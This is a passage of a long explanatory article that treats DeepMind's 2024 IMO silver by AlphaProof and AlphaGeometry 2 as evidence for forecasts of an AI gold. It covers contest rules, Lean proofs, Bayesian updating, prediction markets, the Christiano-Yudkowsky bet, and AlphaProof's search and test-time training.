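# The 2024 Olympiad silver of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 as evidence for forecasts of gold

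## The Olympiad, formal proof and the measurement of forecasts

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind AI systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the foremost mathematics contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). How probable did this result make a gold medal for an AI system a year later?

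### The contest and its medals

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 and takes place each year in a different country. More than a hundred countries send teams of up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university, who work alone. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, with four and a half hours to solve three problems in each. They may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose the problems, which must be new to competitions. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the Jury, which consists mainly of team leaders, picks six problems from it.

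The problems come from four areas: algebra, geometry, number theory (the properties of whole numbers) and combinatorics (counting, arrangement and finite processes). Each day typically has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so Problems 1 and 4 are the easy ones and Problems 3 and 6 the hard ones. Most high school students could not solve even an easier problem, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress. Problems 3 and 6 sometimes give professional mathematicians great difficulty.

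Every Olympiad problem requires a proof, including those that ask for a number or a formula. Solutions are scored in whole points out of seven, and a contestant who finds the right answer without proving it gets at most one point. Team leaders and independent coordinators assess each solution against a marking scheme, then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and, if still unresolved, to the Jury.

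The Jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking. It may give medals to no more than half of the contestants, unless two thirds of its members approve a larger number, and the golds, silvers and bronzes must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. If half of the contestants win medals, about one in twelve (8%) gets gold. The actual share varies because everyone on the same score gets the same medal. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, lists 58 golds in 2024, 72 in 2025 and 55 in 2026, or 9.5%, 11.4% and 8.3% of contestants.

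The Jury has some discretion in setting medal boundaries. Myers compared its past decisions with seven mechanical rules for placing the gold and silver boundaries. Three of these rules would have produced 46 golds in 2024 instead of 58, which would have put the gold threshold above the actual 29 points. DeepMind's distance from gold therefore depended partly on where the Jury set the threshold.

More important for forecasting, the gold threshold depends only on how the students did. An exam that is hard for the students but happens to suit a machine makes gold easier for the machine, and the reverse can also happen. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" for this reason.

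### The difficulty of single problems

The MOHS scale of Evan Chen, an olympiad teacher, is a common reference for the difficulty of individual problems. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) defines ratings in steps of five from 0M, too easy for the IMO, to 60M, completely unsuitable for an exam. A 5M problem is the easiest that could appear at the contest. A 25M problem fits comfortably in the medium slot, and 40M is the lowest rating that is too hard for that slot. Only a handful of students usually solve a 45M problem, and 50M is for the hardest problems ever set. Chen rates the 2024 problems 5M, 25M and 45M on the first day and 10M, 35M and 40M on the second.

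Chen insists that these ratings are one person's opinions, and they sometimes differ widely from contestants' scores. Problem 3 of 2017 is rated 40M, although contestants averaged 0.042 points on it. Chen explains that Problem 2 had used up their time, and that students who later tried Problem 3 on its own often solved it. For 2024, DeepMind described Problem 6, which five contestants solved, as the hardest, while Chen rates Problem 3 above it. By then Chen had grown wary of the scale's popularity. In *MOHS was a mistake*, written as vEnhance (2024), Chen advised stronger students to stop using the scale because arguments over ratings had become tied to their egos.

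Chen's ratings are also harder to apply to AI, because he rates problems for well-trained human students and a machine may find different problems hard. In 2024 AlphaProof solved the problem rated 40M but failed on the one rated 35M.

### Proofs in words and proofs in Lean

A contestant's proof mixes prose and formulas. It leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and the markers judge whether the gaps are harmless. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean is also a proof assistant, a program that can check arguments built on the axioms of mathematics. A course at Imperial College London defines formalizing a piece of mathematics as typing it into such a program.

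LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* begins with about the simplest theorem there is, which takes up two short lines:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  rfl
```

The first line has the name of the theorem and, after the colon, the statement to prove. The second line is the proof. The command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", makes Lean check that both sides compute to the same value. Lean works out 1 + 1, gets 2, and accepts the proof. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, Lean reports an error. A user who has a statement without a proof can write `sorry` as a placeholder, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains. An olympiad problem in Lean is a much longer version of the first line followed by `sorry`, and solving it means replacing `sorry` with a proof.

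Every step of a formal proof must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms, according to the official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so much of the software that helps people write proofs could contain bugs without letting a false theorem through. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Lean* stresses that this check is the same wherever the proof came from. That is useful for AI, since a system can produce thousands of bad attempts and the kernel will reject them without human labour. A language model that writes in ordinary words has far more human text to learn from, as Google DeepMind pointed out, but it can also produce plausible steps that are wrong, and someone has to catch them.

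Lean differs from a human marker in two other ways. It gives no partial credit. An argument with one missing step might earn five or six points from a coordinator, but in Lean it is unfinished. Lean also checks the proof against the statement as typed, even if the translator meant something else. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because they include no negative numbers. A translator who overlooks this can turn a hard problem into a trivial or false one, and the kernel will not detect the error.

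### Odds, likelihood ratios and Brier scores

Bayes' rule describes how far a result like DeepMind's should move a forecast, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not. A 20% chance of rain means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts the odds back to a probability, so odds of 1 to 4 give 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

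When new evidence arrives, the rule, as given in the University of Dundee's *Updating odds*, is

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates it with a murder. Suppose the odds are 1 to 2 that Professor Plum did it rather than Miss Scarlet, and the police find that the weapon was a lead pipe. If Plum would use a lead pipe 60% of the time and Scarlet 6% of the time, the ratio is 10. Multiplying the original odds by 10 gives new odds of 5 to 1, which raises the probability of Plum's guilt from 33% to 83%.

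Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is 1. If Scarlet were as likely as Plum to use a lead pipe, finding one would not help the police decide which of them to arrest. The effect on the probability also depends on the starting point. A ratio of 3 raises a forecast of 50% to 75%, but one of 90% only to 96%. A second piece of evidence counts separately only if it adds something to the first, so two newspapers that print the same agency report count as one piece of evidence.

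For the silver result, the claim is that an AI would reach gold in 2025. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a score of 28 in 2024 if gold was a year away, divided by the probability of that score if gold was further off. Forecasters had to estimate both probabilities, so those who agreed on every fact about AlphaProof could still disagree about how much the result should change their forecasts.

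The Brier score measures how good forecasts were once the outcomes are known. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a forecaster gives a 75% chance of snow for one day and 92% for the next, and it snows on both. The squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.0064, which average about 0.034.

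The score comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by hedging or exaggerating. The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for announcing certainty. Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2, exactly double the modern figure for a yes-or-no event.

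A score on a single event is weak evidence of skill. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened gets a poor score of 0.81, but the forecast may have been correct, since events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten.

### Prediction markets and resolution criteria

Some forecasts come from individuals and others from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a basic contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 40 cents, a trader who puts the probability at 60% expects to gain 20 cents and buys, and such purchases push the price up. Observers therefore read a price of 40 cents as a probability of 40%, but this reading is approximate. Traders tend to overpay for long shots, which makes very low prices less reliable. The later paper *Interpreting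 Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* concludes that prices are useful but sometimes biased estimates of traders' average beliefs.

Some exchanges use play money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite a comparison over the 2003 American football season in which play-money and real-money prices were about equally accurate. The prices can still differ. In August 2003, they implied a 67% chance of George W. Bush's re-election on the real-money exchanges and a 50% chance on a play-money one.

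One of their examples shows how much a deadline matters. In 2003 an exchange listed a contract on whether Admiral John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, would be out of his post by the end of August. The price began at around 40% and jumped to about 80% on July 31, within minutes of reports that he was about to resign. It then slid back towards 50% during August because the reports gave no date. When Poindexter announced on August 12 that he planned to leave on the 29th, it closed at 96%. The forecast probability of gold "by 2025" can likewise fall while confidence in an eventual gold stays high.

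A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether its answer is yes or no. Metaculus is a site where users enter probabilities instead of trading, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who was shown the question could say definitively if the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question on whether the US will lose first place in a named ranking of national economies by a given year does much better.

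Even a carefully worded question can be hard to settle. In 1994 a market paid out according to the number of US Senate seats each party won, and the day after the election a Democratic senator, Richard Shelby, became a Republican. In 2025 traders on the exchange Polymarket bet more than $160 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*, and the exchange could not decide whether his outfit counted as one.

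A forecasting question about IMO gold needs to specify the conditions as well as the score, even though the gold threshold is a published number. DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems, while students have four and a half hours for three. People had also translated the problems into Lean for the systems. If the systems had scored one more point, a question that asked only whether an AI would "win gold at the IMO" would have had no clear answer. If the question had required the students' time limits, the answer would have been no.

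## What forecasters expected before July 2024

### The IMO Grand Challenge

The best-known forecasts of an AI gold took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers around Lean proposed in 2019. At first it was little more than a statement of purpose. In *Team* (Massot and Selsam, 2019), a mathematician asks what the people named on the project's website have agreed to do. Daniel Selsam, one of the organisers, answers that they consider the challenge productive and will help with rules and background tools.

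Under the draft rules in *IMO Grand Challenge*, the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a Lean proof that the kernel can check within ten minutes. Like the students, it has four and a half hours for each set of three problems, but it may use any amount of computing power. It cannot query the internet, and its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest. Each problem is worth seven points with no partial credit, so a gold threshold of 29, as in 2024, requires solving five problems.

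In September 2020 Quanta Magazine called the IMO Grand Challenge a moonshot. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told the magazine that if Lean took part that year, "we'd probably get a zero". The rules never went beyond a preliminary proposal. Rute (2021), who had pressed the organisers for details in the project's chat forum, concluded that the challenge was essentially about whether a computer could win gold.

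*AI Math Olympiad Prize* (Renshaw, Topaz and colleagues, 2023), a November 2023 discussion of a new competition, raised two weaknesses in the challenge's rules. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that two of the three problems on the first day of the 2023 IMO asked contestants to determine a set rather than prove a given statement, and said he had never figured out how to formalize such a task. Jason Rute complained that the challenge had no way to measure or reward partial progress.

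The new competition was the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund from the trading firm XTX Markets. Under its terms, $5 million goes to the first AI model to perform at gold standard in an approved competition, if its makers share it publicly. Entrants read the problems and write their solutions in ordinary language. Rute worried that a company might win gold using proprietary components and that the result would not count.

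Opinion on the likely route to gold was also shifting. In January 2023, Rute was 80% sure that the first computer solutions to the challenge would be formal, down from 99% before Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics (Commelin and Rute, 2023). But ChatGPT's fluent errors had strengthened Johan Commelin's belief that a computer-generated proof needs formal verification.

### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

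In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, were looking for a disagreement they could express in numbers. Christiano expected AI progress to follow fairly smooth trends, while Yudkowsky thought that trends might hold or break and that few people could tell in advance which would happen. Theorem proving was one of the few subjects on which their near-term forecasts differed.

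Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, first said that the Grand Challenge was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if there were a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and an AI met the challenge in 2024. The existing algorithms looked odd to him, as if the field had not yet found its equivalent of the search method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, soon raised it to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025.

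Yudkowsky had little basis for his 16%. Another participant mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least" 16% and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more.

Christiano went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very impressive automated prover would do in each. Gold seemed possible in two, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. This was much better for the machine than he had expected, mainly because he had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* puts this at three of the past ten years. An AI would also have several contests in which it might get a favorable set of problems. Within days, and without any news about AI, he doubled his forecast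 to 8%.

### The terms of February 2022

After OpenAI announced a system that had solved some olympiad problems in formal language, Christiano (2022) restated the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They now concerned whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the Grand Challenge. Christiano put the probability at 8% or less and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Neither cared whether the AI was open-source. However, Yudkowsky's wording was that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, which could include a system finished in the autumn, after that year's contest. They did not settle this difference.

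Christiano separately gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the "hardest problem" in any of those four years. To prevent disputes, he set the rule for choosing that problem in advance. The hardest problem is normally Problem 6. It is Problem 3 if Problem 6 is geometry, or if Problem 3 is combinatorics and Problem 6 is algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, so Problem 3 counted as the hardest.

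Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their reputations on the question and measured the stakes in bits. Yudkowsky gave gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit. If none did, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Commenters objected that even one bit was too much for a question both men had considered for a few hours at most, and Christiano largely agreed.

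Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt growth in AI's powers) from 30% to 50%. A bronze or silver would change neither probability, and Yudkowsky would get no credit for it unless he staked a forecast on it. Christiano considered a bronze or silver much more likely than a gold, "maybe 20%", though he said he had not thought about that number at all.

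This advance statement covered only Christiano's views about AI in general and how his forecasting compared with Yudkowsky's. He did not claim that a silver would leave the chance of a later gold unchanged. In the comments, he described how a lab might win a bronze one year and a silver or gold the next, depending on luck, then try again for gold if it had won only silver.

### Which problems suit a machine

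Christiano based his 8% on which kinds of problems he thought machines could solve. He thought they could solve most olympiad geometry and most three-variable inequalities with little difficulty. Many functional equations, which ask for every function with a given property, also looked easy for them, as did many Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical even for people. He saw the obstacle as what he called ad hoc problems, above all in combinatorics, where a contestant has to find an idea specific to that problem.

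Winning gold is weaker evidence that a machine can solve the hardest problems than it is for a human contestant, because a machine can win gold when the paper has enough problems of the types that suit it. Christiano returned to this in 2025 on the page of the prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He recalled that his main concern had been a fairly traditional theorem prover winning in a year when the gold threshold was 28 or less. He thought the types of problem that suit machines would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years.

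If years are independent, an AI of this standard that entered two contests would have a 19% to 36% chance of at least one gold. The forecast of 8% over four contests therefore also reflected considerable doubt that anyone would build such an AI in time. A silver in 2024 could remove much of that doubt. But an AI that stayed at the same level would still have only a 10% to 20% chance of gold in 2025, so a forecast above that range had to rest on expected improvement.

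The most detailed reply came from a former IMO silver medallist who had recently sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest that shares many of its problem selectors with the IMO. The juror thought an AI that solves most olympiad geometry was already possible in early 2022, since software can turn a diagram into equations and solve them. In a year with two geometry problems, such an AI would score 14 points. Solving the easier combinatorics problem and one problem from algebra or number theory would raise its score to 28 and give it a chance of gold. The juror put more than 50% on machines solving combinatorics problems in the easy slots by 2024, after which gold would depend on one medium problem in algebra or number theory. On the 2015 IMO, the juror thought, a specialised program might have scored 35 without coming close to solving Problem 6, which was combinatorics.

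The juror gave no probability for gold, but the argument implies one well above 8%, and Christiano read it that way. He agreed that 2015 was a good year for machines, but replied that in a typical year an AI would still be unable to solve some of the problems it needed.

Another commenter attacked the 4%, arguing that the IMO's selectors do not care whether a problem is hard for computers, and that Problem 3 of 2005 has a one-line machine proof if someone has written the right routine beforehand. Christiano replied that there was perhaps a 10% chance that an inequality of this kind would be the "hardest problem" in one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Those figures alone imply 5%, but he kept the 4%, having said that he would not revise his predictions further.

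Others thought gold was more likely. One commenter gave 30% on intuition, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would put it above Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano guessed that academics in AI would mostly side with him, but admitted he was uneasy that Yudkowsky's opinion was not the more unusual one. The two probabilities that later made the bet famous were both towards the low end of this discussion.

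### Markets, panels and a $500 bet

A reader of Christiano's post opened the market on Manifold, a play-money exchange. It pays out on "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. An early trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40% and called the trade a steal, but complained that it would lock up the stake for years. Few traders want to tie up a stake for that long to correct a price, so the early figures deserve little weight as considered probabilities. The market's title also gave the deadline as "by 2025" until 25 July 2024, the day of DeepMind's announcement, when it changed to "by the end of 2025". Anyone who read only the old title could have thought that the 2025 contest did not count.

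Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened on 8 March 2021, eight months before the Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange. To qualify, a system must perform at a level equivalent to gold on the most recent IMO, which rules out older problems that may have been in its training data. The median forecast was 2039 in November 2021. By October 2024 it was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025 and a quarter after October 2028. The median had moved about thirteen years earlier in three years, but some of that movement may have followed the silver.

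The "open-source" requirement also made these forecasts later, because an AI that won gold would probably not be open, as a participant in the 2021 exchange pointed out. If forecasters thought that half of the possible winners would be open, an 8% chance of gold for an open AI implied a chance of about 16% for any AI, which is Yudkowsky's figure.

The lowest forecasts came from superforecasters, people who had proved unusually accurate on earlier questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. They forecast, among other things, the year an AI would win IMO gold. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3%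 chance to what happened in July 2025, when an AI won gold, and that the domain experts gave 8.6%.

The experts' figure is close to Christiano's and to the Metaculus one, but the three estimates are not independent, since someone had quoted the Metaculus 8% to Christiano before he settled on his own. Forecasts were also low across the tournament's four AI benchmarks, including the IMO. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill did not make up for their poor sense of how fast AI was moving.

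At the other extreme, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a $500 even-money bet made with Michael Vassar in early 2023. The bet used conditions similar to those on Metaculus, without the open-source requirement. The bettor later confirmed in *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024) that taking the bet meant they put the probability above 50%.

The bettor thought that language models' first guesses were already good enough, and that better search could improve on them wherever a computer could check the result. Models of the time wrote out a solution one step after another, and if it failed they started again from scratch. They didn't try to solve smaller problems first or judge which partial solutions were promising. The argument was close to Yudkowsky's hunch of 2021, but it also proposed a mechanism.

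Some commenters doubted whether a gold medal won by an AI would be fair. One put the chance of gold by 2026 at 30% to 35% for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. The reply was that students also train on earlier problems, and that the newest exam is new to everyone.

Forecasters disagreed more deeply about what kind of AI could win gold. The bettor thought olympiad mathematics was almost the last fundamental thing that people still did better than AI. A commenter expected that AIs excellent at mathematics might be useless at most real tasks, just as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. People who accept the commenter's view have less reason to think gold is distant, because a narrow program would be enough to win it, and less reason to be alarmed when an AI does.

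### Geometry in early 2024

The last substantial evidence before the silver was about geometry. Early in 2024, Google DeepMind presented the first AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a program that makes deductions using fixed rules. A paper in April combined AlphaGeometry with Wu's method, an older technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the best score on a set of 30 IMO geometry problems was now 27, compared with 25.9 for human gold medallists, and concluded that Yudkowsky seemed on track to win.

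The evidence did not support so strong a conclusion. A typical Olympiad paper has one or two geometry problems, worth 7 or 14 points out of 42, and a perfect geometry program would still need at least two more full solutions for gold. In 2022, Christiano and the more optimistic juror had both expected machines to solve most geometry problems, so the new score mainly confirmed a point on which they agreed. It provided little evidence about algebra and number theory, and none about combinatorics.

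The 2022 discussion had made geometry sound easier than it was. In the 2023 thread by Renshaw and colleagues, Joseph Myers explained that solving polynomial equations is often not enough, because many IMO problems depend on how the figure is arranged. Problem 2 of 2023 requires a proof that two lines meet on the internal bisector of an angle, and the polynomials do not distinguish the internal bisector from the external one. Problem 6 requires a proof that certain circles have two points in common, which the equations do not distinguish from one. Methods that can handle such conditions are much slower. A score of 27 out of 30 was therefore good evidence that a program could do in practice what the forecasters of 2022 had taken for granted.

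The Manifold price was probably around 50% or lower just before DeepMind's announcement. A commenter in *AI achieves silver medal standard* quoted 69% after the announcement, and the market's page shows a jump of 20 percentage points around the first reports of the silver.

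## How AlphaProof solved three problems in up to three days

### The run and the marks

The organizers of the 2024 IMO gave DeepMind the six problems, and two outside mathematicians, whom DeepMind had agreed on beforehand, marked the answers under the contest's rules. Timothy Gowers has won an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Joseph Myers has won two IMO golds and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper that described AlphaProof more than a year later, reports that DeepMind stopped the system's main training and fixed all its settings before the problems came out.

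People at DeepMind translated five of the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which proved Problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem. Lean's kernel checked AlphaProof's proofs, and then Gowers and Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold. Lean accepts only complete proofs, so another point would have required either a fifth solution or partial credit from the judges for an unfinished proof.

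Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the full text of the problems. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is divisible by n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers.

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as the positive integer n increases. The only such pair is a = b = 1, for which the divisor is always 2.

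Problem 6 concerns functions f that turn rational numbers into rational numbers. For every choice of x and y, at least one of two equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to show that, for any such function, f(r) + f(−r) takes only a limited number of different values as r varies, and to find the smallest limit that always works, which is 2.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

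DeepMind started with about a million mathematics problems in ordinary language. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, turned them into about 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in many different ways. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes the proof steps. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each step is a tactic, a command that changes the list of goals still to prove. The network takes the known facts and the open goals as input, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many steps remain.

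Each tactic leads to a new list of goals, for which the network suggests further tactics, so the possible proofs form a tree. The tree is far too large to explore completely. At each point the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1).

Q estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. It equals 0.99 raised to one less than the number of remaining steps, so a tactic with one step to go gets 1 and a tactic with 50 steps to go gets about 0.61. P reflects how strongly the network favours the tactic, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all tactics at that point. The factor c sets the weight of exploration. As n grows, the second term shrinks, so the search eventually leaves a branch that only looked good at the start.

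Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. For example, a proof that a number is divisible by 6 can be split into proofs that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. The search then works on the part that looks hardest, because failing to prove it would make any work on the other parts useless.

The steps of each proof or disproof that Lean accepts become training data for the network. The improved network then solves harder statements, which supply more data. Failed attempts do not change the network. A scheduling program more often selects statements that the network solves only some of the time, and it allows a longer search after each failure. The design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

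### Training on the contest problem itself

For the contest problems, AlphaProof also used test-time reinforcement learning, in which training continues during the attempt. Gemini and some simpler programs first generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem in Lean. Some variants are special cases or generalizations, and others are intermediate claims that might help in a proof. The most promising variants are used as examples for generating more, for up to 15 rounds. A copy of the trained network then learns from the target problem and its variants through the same process as before.

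Problem 1 shows why this can help. A natural variant would be to prove that no α strictly between 0 and 1 works, which is fairly easy. Let m be the first whole number for which mα is at least 1. The first m − 1 terms of the sum are then 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not divisible by m. A similar argument covers α between −1 and 0. Adding an even integer to α does not affect whether the sums are divisible by n, so every non-integer α can be moved into one of these two ranges. The two cases therefore make up most of Chen's solution. A network that had learned to prove the variants would be close to a proof of the whole problem.

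Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind gave similar examples in a podcast, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some bound. *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (Rute, 2024) reports these remarks, along with Kohli's comment that earlier methods could not have solved the problems even with months of computing. Rute suspected that training on variants was AlphaProof's main advance. Ordinary searches waste effort because their branches share no information. If one branch spends a long time on a certain type of goal, another may spend just as long on a similar one. With training, lessons from one attempt carry over to all later ones.

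The benchmark results in the *Nature* paper support Rute's guess. DeepMind tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and varied the amount of computing per problem, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | All 258 problems | Algebra | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% |
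| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

Test-time training added almost 15 percentage points to the result of 12 hours of search, but used up to a thousand times as much computing. The last tenfold increase, from 50 to 500 TPU-days, added only 4.4 points. A richer laboratory could not have expected to solve a fifth problem in 2024 just by running the same system on more chips.

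The table also suggests that AlphaProof had some luck at the contest. At the highest solve rates shown, a system given two algebra problems and one number theory problem of average difficulty would solve all three about 40% of the time (0.726 × 0.726 × 0.757), if its successes were independent. This figure is rough because Problem 1 was easier than average, Problem 6 was much harder, and the tested version may have differed from the one used in July 2024.

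In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, a reader asked why the paper's chart of results marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. If the chart is right, the benchmark run failed on a problem that the contest run had solved, which is another small sign that chance affected which problems AlphaProof solved.

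### What DeepMind disclosed about the computing

Most of the known computing took place before the contest. Hubert and colleagues report that translating the training problems took about 100,000 TPU-days and that the main training took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. They report two to three days of test-time training for each of Problems 1, 2 and 6, but not the number of chips used. If a problem used 500 TPU-days, the largest budget in the benchmark, over two and a half days, it would have occupied 200 chips. The real number could be much larger or smaller.

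In July 2024 the public knew far less. Google DeepMind said that its systems had solved one problem within minutes and taken up to three days on the others, and that training had continued during the contest on "self-generated variations" of the problems. It gave no figures for the hardware. Lean users tried to work out the missing details in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a thread started by Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team. The mathematician Floris van Doorn wondered how much computing power DeepMind had used. Rute could not tell whether the three days had been spent on one giant search, many separate ones or something else.

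By October, a talk by David Silver, one of the project's advisers, had confirmed that AlphaProof searched for proofs tactic by tactic and trained on variants of a problem while attempting it. The computing figures and benchmark results appeared only in November 2025, four months after the next IMO. People who forecast a gold for 2025 therefore did not know how AlphaProof's success depended on computing, which was one of the most useful things to know about its prospects.

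### Two ways to solve Problem 6

The official human solution to Problem 6 proves a few general properties of the function f and then finishes with a short argument. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6* follows this solution.

The notation a → b means f(a) = b. The problem's condition then becomes a rule for combining arrows: if a → b and c → d, then a + d → b + c or b + c → a + d.

When x and y are equal, both equations in the problem become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). If two inputs a and b have the same output, putting them into the condition gives a = b whichever equation holds, so different inputs have different outputs. Setting x = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0.

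Next, setting y = −f(x) in either equation gives f(−f(x)) = −x. In terms of arrows, a → b implies −b → −a. This is the key observation because it lets a solver reverse any arrow by changing the signs.

Now suppose that f(a) + f(−a) = u and f(c) + f(−c) = v, where u and v are different. Write b for f(a) and d for f(c). Since f(−a) = u − b, reversing that arrow gives b − u → a. The same step for c gives d − v → c. There are now two short chains:

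b − u → a → b  and  d − v → c → d.

Combining a → b with d − v → c gives an arrow between a + c and b + d − v, in one direction or the other. Combining b − u → a with c → d gives an arrow between a + c and b + d − u. The two arrows cannot both start at a + c, because f has only one output for each input, and they cannot both end there, because different inputs have different outputs. So one of them starts at a + c and the other ends there.

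Suppose that the arrow from a + c leads to b + d − v. Combining it with −d → −c, the reverse of c → d, gives a → b − v or b − v → a. In the first case, v = 0 because a → b. In the second case, v = u because b − u → a, and this contradicts the assumption that u and v differ. Hence v = 0. If the arrow from a + c leads to b + d − u instead, the same argument shows that u = 0.

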